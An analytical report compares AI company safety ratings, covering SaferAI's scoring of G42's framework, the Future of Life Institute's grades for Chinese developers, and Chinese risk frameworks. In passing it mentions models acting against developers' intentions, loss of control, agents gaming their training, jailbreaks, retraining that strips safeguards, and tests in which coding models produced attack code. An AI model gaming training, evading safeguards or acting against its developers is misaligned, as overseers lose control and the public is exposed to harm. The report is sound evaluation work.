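Other gaps are harder to excuse. G42 doesn't state how much risk it would accept, apart from what its thresholds imply, and scored 7% for risk tolerance. It has no method for working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It also has no plan for models that act against their developers' intentions, and scored 2% in that section. G42 lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as subjects it might add later. Its narrow coverage of known risks scored 25%, against 75% for Google DeepMind. That difference lowered G42's overall score by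 2.5 points, more than the outside audits added.

### What earned the governance marks

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a management committee made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. It reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and decisions to escalate a problem, and it receives test results for G42's most advanced models at least every six months. SaferAI gave G42 90% for this committee but 0% for oversight by the board of directors, because the framework doesn't provide for any.

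SaferAI cites one sentence, which lists the committee's members, as evidence for four criteria: the committee itself, a risk officer, people who can challenge management, and public description of governance. G42 gets about 2 of its 24 points from that sentence on the first three criteria. The 50% score for people who can challenge management looks generous. SaferAI assumed that the committee plays this role, but the committee also makes the decisions, and risk management in other industries tries to separate those roles.

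G42's score for its reporting channel also looks too high. G42 says it will let employees report concerns anonymously and will deal with the reports promptly, and SaferAI gave it 90%. The passage SaferAI quotes doesn't mention protection from retaliation. Microsoft promises both anonymity and protection, but got 75%. Anthropic also got 90%, but it promises to protect people who report and to pass some complaints to its board.

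G42's 90% for outside audits is harder to judge. G42 says these yearly audits will "verify compliance with the Framework", and SaferAI gave its internal audits 25% because they only check compliance. The criterion for outside audits does accept compliance checks, but Anthropic got only 75% for similar outside reviews, partly because it says openly that they cover procedure and not results. G42 doesn't say whether its audits cover results. It does separately promise a yearly outside review of whether the framework is adequate, which is some reason for a higher mark.

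SaferAI was also strict with G42 in places. It gave G42's promise to stop 25%, partly because G42 would respond to weak deployment safeguards by restricting deployment but not halting development. But the criterion asks for a pause in development, deployment or both. G42's rule also makes some sense because customers can't misuse a model that G42 hasn't deployed to them, though thieves can still steal it. The low mark is fairer on the criterion's other requirements, since G42 doesn't explain how it would carry out a pause or withdraw a model that customers already use.

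G42 also scored 90% for sharing information with peers and government. It promises to share threat intelligence with other companies and to give more detailed information to the UAE government, with which it has close ties. The recipient's independence doesn't affect the mark, because the criterion covers only what a company shares and with whom.

All of these marks measure what companies promise to do. Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could get high marks for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. They also warn that a company might not keep its word. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with strong internal practices but a thin framework would score too low, which SaferAI accepts because it thinks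 companies should publish these commitments.

Promises can also be easier to make for a company whose models aren't among the most advanced. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta has the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading companies might learn from the others, or that the others can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's promise to stop would be a serious burden only if a model reached one of the thresholds and the company's security wasn't good enough.

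### Did the rubric miss anything in G42's framework?

Three features of the framework are unusual, and the rubric has little or no place for them.

Language is the clearest case of a safety issue that SaferAI's rubric leaves out, since none of its 65 criteria mentions it. G42 says it may test models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. This could matter a lot for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Arabic. SaferAI quotes G42's sentence but comments only on the company's testing techniques in general. Even with a criterion for language, G42 might not have earned much credit, because it wrote only that it "may" do this testing.

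G42 also considers biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA and proteins instead of ordinary text. It admits there is less research on how to test these tools or make them safe, and says it needs to develop new measures. SaferAI quotes this, but its list of main risks was written for chatbots and has no separate entry for such tools.

The third is the presumption that a weaker model is safe if someone has already cleared a stronger one. This would suit many companies that can't afford a full set of tests for every release, including some in China. SaferAI counts it as part of G42's decision process, which scored 75%, but doesn't ask whether it is a sound way to screen models. It might not be, because a model could trail on the benchmarks G42 chooses and still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

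These omissions can't have lowered G42's score much, because most of the framework is in a form that SaferAI already recognises. Like Anthropic's policy, it is built on capability thresholds and rising levels of safeguards. G42's rating is therefore little evidence of how SaferAI would treat a company that limits the same risks in a very different way.

### How much did SaferAI's help matter?

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing G42's framework, and repeat this when they discuss G42's results. They don't say how much SaferAI wrote. G42 says it worked with SaferAI and METR to narrow its list of dangerous capabilities.

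Help from METR and SaferAI directly raised G42's score on one criterion. SaferAI gave G42 50% for having outsiders check its account of how harm could happen, citing G42's consultation with METR and with SaferAI itself. That added one point to G42's overall score. Meta scored 25% on the same criterion and Google DeepMind 0%. METR's finding that G42 has all nine of METR's common elements isn't fully independent either, since METR had advised on the list of capabilities at the centre of the framework.

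The help could also have made the framework better, steered G42 towards what SaferAI looks for, or made the graders more generous.

There is some evidence that SaferAI did not steer G42's framework. If SaferAI had shaped it around its own ideas, G42 should have scored well on what SaferAI cares about most, such as a stated risk tolerance and detailed scenarios of how harm could happen. G42 scored 7% for risk tolerance and 15% for risk modelling, against Meta's 22% and 41%. Close tailoring to SaferAI's 65 criteria is also unlikely because the paper behind them came out only in February 2025, and G42 had published its framework by March. However, SaferAI was obviously thinking about governance by then, and G42 scored best on governance.

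SaferAI may have marked G42 too generously on governance, but that isn't enough to explain the result. If a stricter grader gave G42 50% for outside audits, 25% for the reporting channel, 10% for people who can challenge management, and nothing for consulting SaferAI and METR, G42 would lose about 2.9 points. It would then be roughly level with Meta and still about a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Because SaferAI published its evidence, someone with no ties to SaferAI or G42 could rescore these criteria and settle most of the question.

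The remaining possibility is that the help made the framework better. This is hard to distinguish from steering without seeing earlier drafts. A company that learns from its assessor to arrange outside audits may improve its score even if the audits never happen, but its safety practices improve only if they do.

### What Naver's low score adds

G42's third place is good evidence against a large, automatic penalty for being outside the West. A smaller penalty is still possible, because we don't know what the same document would have scored with an American company's name on it. Naver, the only other non-Western developer in the ratings, came eleventh of twelve. The two average 17%, against 19.5% for the ten Western developers. That's a small difference, but without G42 the only non-Western score would be Naver's 10%.

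SaferAI does not appear to have refused credit for unfamiliar ways of managing risk, which would have made Naver's result more worrying. Naver says that its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision on risk, and SaferAI gave it 90% for this, the joint highest mark with OpenAI. That provision accounts for 9 of Naver's 17 points on governance. SaferAI also gave Naver 90% for promising to repeat its tests every three months or whenever a model's performance increases sixfold, compared with 50% for G42.

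Naver lost marks on more basic things. It scored 0% for security measures, 0% for showing that its tests would reveal everything a model can do, and 10% for deployment safeguards. SaferAI found only a few safeguards in the framework, with no link to particular risks. Cohere and Magic, two Western companies, scored 8% and 11%, close to Naver, so a thin framework seems to do badly wherever it comes from.

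SaferAI's help could also explain some of the gap between G42 and Naver, since SaferAI discloses having helped with G42's framework but not Naver's, though two companies are too few to establish this. Naver trails G42 on all four dimensions, and governance accounts for only about a third of the gap, so help with a few governance clauses wouldn't explain most of it.

Naver's 0% for security is also the score most likely to understate what a company does. A large internet company almost certainly protects its systems, but Naver's framework doesn't describe how. Amazon got 74% for nearly three pages on its security arrangements. If Naver could truthfully publish a comparable description, its overall score would rise from 10% to about 13% without any change in how it protects its models.

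## How does the AI Safety Index grade Chinese companies without a framework?

Unlike SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute also grades companies without a framework. Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains in its AI Safety Index, and panellists can consider other evidence even in that domain. In the Summer 2026 edition, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- overall and DeepSeek got an F. The lack of a framework clearly hurt their grades, but it hurt Mistral, which also has none, at least as much. It's harder to tell how much credit the panel gave Chinese companies for following Chinese rules.

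### From evidence to grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose companies that ranked highest on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, on 11 April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company continues to invest in very advanced AI. The focus on the strongest models probably explains why the index covers no Gulf company.

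Staff then collect evidence on the 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how its models score on safety benchmarks, and whether employees can safely report concerns. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, and the rest comes from benchmark results, outside research and the press. Staff arrange it in grading sheets with a column for each company. For many indicators, they add the closest passages from the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws.

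The institute also sends each company a survey about matters that companies often don't publish. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Not answering counts against a company in two ways, because the panel has less evidence and because answering the survey is itself an indicator. Z.ai had also answered for the previous edition, when five of eight companies took part. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called that "a win for transparency".

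Only one of the seven experts on the Summer 2026 panel, Yi Zeng, is based in China. He is a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The others are Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who both work in Montreal, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Not every panellist grades every domain. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently from the other panellists.

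Each panellist gives a company one letter grade per domain. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one panellist might give the most weight to a missing framework and another to the company's safety team. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the panellists' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. The four indicators for safety frameworks therefore count for as much as the ten for information sharing. A company that improved by a full letter in one domain would gain about 0.17 overall.

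A company can get an F in a domain without scoring zero. If five panellists gave it three Fs, a D and a C, its average would be 0.6, and judging by the published scores, anything below 0.7 becomes an F. In Summer 2026, DeepSeek got a D- in two domains and an F in four. If every panellist had given it an F in those four, its overall score could not have been higher than 0.33. It was 0.47, so some panellists evidently gave it a higher grade in at least one of those domains.

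The institute also seems to round down, which makes small changes look larger. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, and its grade in the results table went from C+ to C.

### The Chinese grades over three editions

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Z.ai and DeepSeek an F in its Summer 2025 edition. The institute cautioned that the index scores companies on norms that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. For the Winter 2025 edition, it briefed the panel on Chinese regulation. Both companies rose to a D in that edition, according to the full report.

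| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |

By Summer 2026, Z.ai had lost about half of its gain and DeepSeek most of its gain. Z.ai ranked fifth of nine companies, Alibaba sixth and DeepSeek eighth. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story published by NDTV, mistakenly swaps Z.ai's and DeepSeek's places.

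These were still the latest grades on 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page listed no edition newer than Summer 2026. The institute aims to publish twice a year and released the Winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025.

### Did the briefing change the grades?

The briefing sorts Chinese rules into five groups: national laws and regulations, local ones, voluntary technical standards, drafts, and policy guidance. For each group, the Future of Life Institute explains what the rules mean for companies and how officials enforce them. The sheets for each domain then summarise the relevant rules. The institute wanted panellists to judge Chinese evidence in China's regulatory setting, without assumptions from the US and Europe, and hoped this would reduce systematic bias.

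The institute left the panellists to decide how much weight to give the rules. American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often face draft laws and standards that are not yet in force. The institute told the panel that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow voluntary commitments or these pending rules. It also suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things from them.

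The timing suggests that the briefing helped. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65 in the first edition that included it. There is also more direct evidence that at least some panellists took Chinese law into account. The Future of Life Institute reported that panellists "noted and commended" several practices the law requires, including labels on AI-generated content and incident reporting. It said such rules give Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

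But the companies had also changed, so a panellist could have raised both grades without reading the briefing. Z.ai had disclosed more about how it assesses risk and let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship. DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks, and the company had helped write standards for dealing with them.

The Summer 2026 edition is a useful check because the institute kept the briefing and the Chinese companies' scores fell anyway. The table shows each domain grade in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, with xAI and Mistral included for comparison. Mistral has only Summer 2026 grades because it was new to the index.

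| Domain (indicators in 2026) | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | D+ → F | D → F | D → F | D → D- | F |
| Current Harms (9) | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- | F → F | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F | D+ → D | F |
| Existential Safety (4) | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F | F |
| Governance and Accountability (4) | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F | D → F | F |
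| Information Sharing (10) | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- | C → D | D- |

All three Chinese companies received lower grades in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. So did the American company xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment, so the cause of the decline was not specific to China. One possible cause is a stricter panel. Two of the eight panellists from Winter 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left, and Trager had joined. Such a change can affect the grades when only a few people grade a domain.

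The indicators also changed, but the conversion from letters to numbers stayed the same. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba improved in that domain and now outscore Meta, which got a D- after panellists cited its record on children's safety. Of all the domains, Current Harms depends most on how models behave and least on companies' published policies.

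The evidence changes from one edition to the next because the institute assesses each company's current flagship model. For Z.ai's GLM-5, the Risk Assessment sheet records that Z.ai did not describe its safety evaluations. It lists a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but notes that this is "not related to risk assessment". Anthropic's results on the same test appear as part of its assessment of cyber risk. There's a fair reason for the difference. Anthropic used the test to judge how dangerous its model was, while Z.ai's technical report gave the score without such a judgement. Still, a Chinese company could run the relevant test, publish the result and get no credit because it presented the score as an achievement.

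The briefing probably raised the Chinese grades a little in Winter 2025, mainly on matters where Chinese law already binds companies. It was much less likely to raise grades on severe risks, because the Future of Life Institute told panellists in the Risk Assessment summary that no binding national rule explicitly addresses those risks. A panellist who had assumed that the Chinese government was checking models for them might have lowered a grade after reading that. The institute could test the briefing's effect more easily than anyone else by having some panellists grade the same sheets without it.

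### What the panel saw under Safety Frameworks

The Safety Frameworks sheets have 13 rows, on subjects such as setting a risk tolerance, monitoring and audits. The institute took the structure from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence but did not take part in the grading. For a company with a framework, each row summarises what the framework contains on that subject.

The three Chinese companies have no framework to summarise, so in seven of the rows the institute quoted clauses from the China AI Safety Commitments. In the row on decision-making, for instance, it quoted a clause on companies designating a leader for AI safety and setting up specialised teams. Nearly all of these cells include a note that the companies have signed the commitments but not published frameworks, and that the commitments are "just for reference".

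Five more rows have only "Not applicable" for all three companies. They cover the search for unknown risks, the thresholds that put a risk tolerance into practice, advice and challenge, audits, and oversight. In the last row, on safety culture, DeepSeek and Alibaba also have "Not applicable", but Z.ai's cell describes its Safety Center, a team of at least ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). That is the only evidence in the 13 rows about what a particular Chinese company does.

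"Not applicable" is a poor label for these gaps. Meta's framework doesn't describe any audits, and the institute wrote that in Meta's cell. In the Chinese cells, "Not applicable" could mean that a company has no audits, that it has audits but hasn't published anything about them, or that the question doesn't apply to it. A panellist who took it to mean "no audits" had a reason to give an F, while one who skipped the row would have graded on the pledge alone. The institute acknowledges the wider problem that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

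On the index's grading scale, an F means "no credible framework", and a D means a weak one with vague descriptions of risks and safeguards. If the scale were applied literally, all three Chinese companies should have got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- because panellists gave them some credit for their safety teams and a little for signing a pledge. One panellist, however, dismissed such pledges as "generic".

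Alibaba got a D- and DeepSeek an F, although their cells in these sheets are identical. However, the panellists had the sheets for all six domains, and the institute elsewhere credits Alibaba with safety work by both the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. It's reasonable to take that work into account, but it means a grade for safety frameworks can depend on evidence unrelated to any framework. The gap between the two companies might also be tiny, since an average of 0.69 would be an F and 0.70 a D-.

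The institute also left the Seoul Commitments out of Z.ai's column in the sheets, although Z.ai had signed them as well as the Chinese pledge quoted there. Mistral's column does quote the Seoul text. In the row on putting a risk tolerance into practice, Mistral's cell therefore quotes the promise to set thresholds that can be checked, while Z.ai's reads "Not applicable", even though Z.ai made the same promise. The omission probably didn't hurt Z.ai's grade much, because Mistral got an F anyway. A reminder that Z.ai had promised a framework and missed the deadline might even have lowered its grade.

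Panellists also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence in Governance and Accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F, while Alibaba got a D- even though panellists cited documented retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. A company with a documented incident can therefore score higher than companies the panel knows almost nothing about.

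### Mistral and xAI as comparisons

Mistral, a French company, is the best available comparison for checking whether the panel judged Chinese companies more harshly for lacking a framework. Its column in the Safety Frameworks sheets is much like the Chinese companies' columns, with clauses from a pledge in seven rows and "Not applicable" in six. It also didn't answer the survey. Mistral got an F, the same as DeepSeek and worse than Z.ai and Alibaba, so the grades show no sign of an extra penalty for being Chinese.

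Mistral is a weak control, though, because it is only one company and did badly for other reasons as well. Its models performed poorly on safety benchmarks, and panellists found its leaders dismissive of severe risks, which may have influenced their view of everything else. The comparison also can't show whether the criteria suit Chinese companies, only that the panel was no harder on them than on a French company in the same position.

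Mistral told AFP, in a story published by NDTV, that the index isn't suited to its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, and so do Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index might therefore fit open-model developers badly, and affect Chinese companies mainly because they tend to release open models. For safety frameworks at least, releasing open models is not a strong excuse. Meta, which got a C-, has a framework that covers open releases and requires safeguards to hold up against realistic attackers, including people who retrain the model.

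xAI has a framework and got a D for it, a third of a letter above Z.ai and Alibaba. Its framework includes some numerical thresholds, but it doesn't name who decides on a release, describe any audits or tie the thresholds to particular safeguards. Publishing a thin document evidently earns little. If Z.ai published something comparable and moved up from D- to D, its overall score would rise by only about 0.05.

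xAI's framework also gives some idea of how much the grading itself varies. It dates from August 2025, so the panel graded the same document in both editions, and its grade slipped from D+ to D. OpenAI's framework hadn't changed either, and it kept its C+. A change of one step can therefore happen without the company doing anything, which is a reason not to make much of Alibaba's rise from F to D-.

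xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, mostly because of its F for Current Harms, where panellists cited the reported mass generation of sexual images of children. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the three companies with failing grades were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They come from three continents, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. The failing grades support that conclusion, but the top four places all went to American-owned companies.

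### Credit for following rules, and blame for relying on them

The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same recommendations, word for word. It tells each company to publish a framework, and says the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". But it also criticises each company for relying on the state, telling it to "move beyond passive deference to regulation" because leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

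The two comments are easier to reconcile if they apply to different risks. The charge of passivity is about existential safety, meaning whether a company could keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the briefing, no Chinese law, technical standard or draft covers this, only broad principles and speeches by leaders. A company that defers to the government on existential safety is therefore relying on rules that don't exist yet, which is not an adequate plan. China does have rules for labelling AI-generated content, and companies should follow them.

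However, the institute hasn't been consistent about deference. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a meaningful step towards external oversight. The institute could defend both positions, because letting the authorities step in during an emergency is different from having no strategy of one's own. But a company that read both reports might reasonably wonder how much it should defer. Identical advice also isn't much help to three companies whose conduct differs, especially when only one answered the survey.

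The panel is also sceptical of company promises. It criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause, and concluded that frontier AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance. Axios similarly concluded that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting alternative in place. These conclusions seem to support giving state rules more credit, at least where they cover the relevant risks.

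Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which one panellist thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade has some justification, because Anthropic had also published a second framework to comply with new laws and promised outside reviews of some of its risk reports. But the panel gave Anthropic far more credit for a detailed set of promises, one of which it had just loosened, than it gave Chinese companies for operating under rules they can't loosen themselves. The best defence of that judgement is that the Chinese rules barely cover catastrophic risks.

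## What do assessments and frameworks made in China look for?

Chinese institutions that study catastrophic AI risks look for most of the same things as SaferAI and METR. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance which results would be too dangerous, and strengthen their safeguards to match. They also focus heavily on open-weight models, which Chinese companies often release. The overlap weakens the charge that the usual criteria are Western, but only somewhat, because the Chinese authors had read the American policies and some of them work with the people who developed the Western rubrics. Assessors closer to the Chinese state emphasize other things.

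### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework is meant to give developers of general-purpose models an example they can adopt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to open-weight models in November 2026. Five of the paper's authors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai.

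A developer that followed the framework would go through six stages:

- risk identification: list the ways a model could cause severe harm
- risk thresholds: decide which outcomes are unacceptable and what would give early warning of them
- risk analysis: plan before training, test before release and keep monitoring afterwards
- risk evaluation: put the model in a green, yellow or red zone
- risk mitigation: apply the safeguards that the zone requires
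- risk governance: settle who oversees the process and what outsiders can see

Each threshold pairs a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, with a yellow line, which gives early warning that a model is getting close to it. For biology, one red line in the 2025 version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers can check for this with public benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which G42 also uses. A model that reaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and authorisation before it goes further. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

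Version 2.0 has red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. This list is much broader than G42's and close to Google DeepMind's. An assessor checking whether a framework covers the main catastrophic risks would therefore ask much the same question in Shanghai as in London or San Francisco.

The Chinese researchers drew on work from outside China for this list, and they acknowledge it. Shanghai AI Lab bases its safety work on what it calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should advance together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as complementing and extending policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Tse and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment, the EU's Code of Practice and guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, along with Chinese sources such as TC260,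 the national cybersecurity standards committee. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes Shanghai AI Lab's work as building on global best practices.

The November document is the nearest thing to a Z.ai safety framework so far. It probably doesn't fulfil the promise Z.ai made at Seoul, because Tse and colleagues describe what developers in general should do and don't commit Z.ai to any of it. The document covers most of the subjects in SaferAI's rubric, but SaferAI scores commitments, so it would find very little to score. Still, Z.ai can no longer say that frameworks of this kind are foreign to how it works, since three of its people helped write one.

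### How it compares with SaferAI's four parts

The table compares the open-weight framework with the four parts of risk management that Campos and colleagues set out and SaferAI scores.

| Part | What matches | What the Chinese framework adds | What is missing or thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A list of known risks and the people who could cause them | Flaws that spread from one open model to everything built on it | A systematic search for unknown risks |
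| Analysis and evaluation | Early-warning and unacceptable levels; tests before release | Tests on deliberately altered models; society's ability to absorb harm | A numerical risk tolerance |
| Treatment | Layers of safeguards; staged release | Measures for companies that host or adapt the model | A measurable level that safeguards must reach |
| Governance | Risk committees, internal audits, access for outside auditors | Duties for everyone along the chain from developer to user | A reporting channel for employees |

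The last column applies only to the open-weight framework, which leaves much of a developer's internal organisation to version 2.0. A reporting channel could reasonably be covered in that version instead.

Most of the gaps are also common in the West. Meta, for example, scored poorly for risk tolerance in SaferAI's rating. Tse and colleagues ask developers to make a "holistic judgment" instead of setting a separate test for each factor, which makes their thresholds harder for outsiders to check. Two developers could run the same tests on similar models, put them in different zones, and both claim to have followed the framework.

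Their treatment of loss of control is odd. They adopt version 2.0's red lines for it but leave it out of their list of risks from open-weight release, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. The evidence may well be thin, but they also point out that a developer can't recall a published model and that fixes only reach copies whose owners install them. Being able to withdraw a model would be useful if it started acting against its developer's intentions. They say they will add the risk if evidence emerges, but by then the models would already be public.

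### What open weights change

The biggest additions deal with models that people can run on their own computers, a problem that G42's framework and most others largely avoid. Developers usually plan to manage a fairly dangerous model by checking who its customers are, filtering their requests and cutting off anyone who abuses it. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework relied on these measures too. None of them works once people can run the model themselves, and the safety training that remains is often easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from it.

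Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set lower capability thresholds for an open model than for a closed one. This follows from the reasoning of Campos and colleagues. Once the weights are public, only controls that survive tampering count towards the level of control c, so the highest acceptable capability k must be lower to keep the yearly risk R(k, c) below the same limit. Tse and colleagues don't estimate how much lower the thresholds should be.

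They also want developers to test the most dangerous version someone could make from a model, since an ordinary test of the released version shows only the minimum it can do. To do this, the developer retrains its own model for biological or cyber misuse and compares the result with models that are already available. The people who might modify a model this way range from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with resources like a developer's. These groups can't be treated separately, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everyone else.

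Because safeguards are so fragile, the framework's strongest recommendation is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. No one can recover knowledge that a model never learned, although a user can still supply it through a search tool or a prompt. Moonshot says it had already taken a version of this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Staged release is the other main tool. A developer can start with vetted researchers, move on to a hosted service and publish the weights last. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's account of its own conduct, in a document its staff co-wrote.

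A rubric designed around closed models could easily misjudge this kind of work. For example, METR's nine elements include security of model weights. Preventing theft matters a great deal before release and for models that a developer holds back, but not once anyone can download the weights for free. For an open release, it would be more useful to know whether the developer had tested a tampered version of the model and what would make it keep the weights private.

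Two of the framework's other ideas look less safe to copy. One is societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model could be acceptable in a society with strong cyber defences and screening of DNA orders, but unacceptable in one without them. That's sensible for a product sold in one country, but an open model is available everywhere at once, so the relevant society is probably the least prepared one it could harm. Developers also have a commercial reason to be optimistic about how much harm the world can absorb.

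The other is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Under the framework, a model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs only light measures. This saves effort on models that add little, but it also loosens the standard every time a rival releases something stronger. Moonshot's promise about open weights had the same problem. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and ask developers to review the cumulative trend, but they don't say what total would be too much.

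### What the tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports Shanghai AI Lab's tests of frontier models in seven risk areas under the first version of its framework. No model crossed a red line, and none reached a yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research and development. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at persuading people.

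The framework can produce unwelcome results, as it did for persuasion. But reaching the yellow zone had no automatic consequences. Although the framework calls for extra safeguards and authorisation, Shanghai AI Lab could not require other developers to adopt them.

Issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes PACEbench, a hacking test built by researchers at the lab and two partner institutions, who thought earlier tests were too easy. Models aren't told which of several computers are vulnerable, may have to chain attacks together and sometimes have to get past real defences. The seven frontier models tested completed some simple tasks with a single vulnerability but did much worse on complex ones, and none got past a web application firewall, a common filter that protects websites. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a significant threat in real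 cyberattacks.

The lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), makes the test harder with 17 difficult scenarios and adds a system for finding and patching vulnerabilities automatically. Readers shouldn't rely much on reassuring results from 2025 in any case, since models have become much better at hacking.

CAICT reached a less favorable conclusion about Chinese models in November 2025, when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for errors and for misuse. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks.

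CAICT, an institution close to the Chinese government, published these bad results for three large Chinese companies. Someone who read only the companies' published policies would have learned none of this. Western criticism that these models lacked good safeguards against cyber misuse would have matched CAICT's findings.

Parts of CAICT's report fit the Western pattern less well. CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control over highly advanced AI medium-low priority because the harm would be very severe but seems unlikely soon. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, gives existential safety a sixth of each company's overall score. CAICT's report also doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

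CAICT also compared safety tests made in China with foreign ones and found that they use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones more often check whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. The Shanghai framework is therefore unusual among Chinese assessments. A rubric based on what Chinese testers most often measure would look much less like SaferAI's.

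This doesn't mean that Western rubrics should add a criterion for compliance with Chinese values. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Refusing to discuss a political subject doesn't make a model less likely to help someone make a pathogen. But a developer that devotes most of its testing to content rules may do a lot of work that a rubric for catastrophic risks rightly ignores. Its low score would then accurately reflect its work on catastrophic risks, but not how hard its safety staff work overall.

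### Concordia AI's reports and monitoring platform

Concordia AI's annual reports cover China as a whole and don't grade companies. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial share of them. It also covered diplomatic steps such as China's decision to sign the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit. The latest edition came out in July 2026. Between reports, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, follows individual developers. It recently covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's work to stop AI agents from gaming their training.

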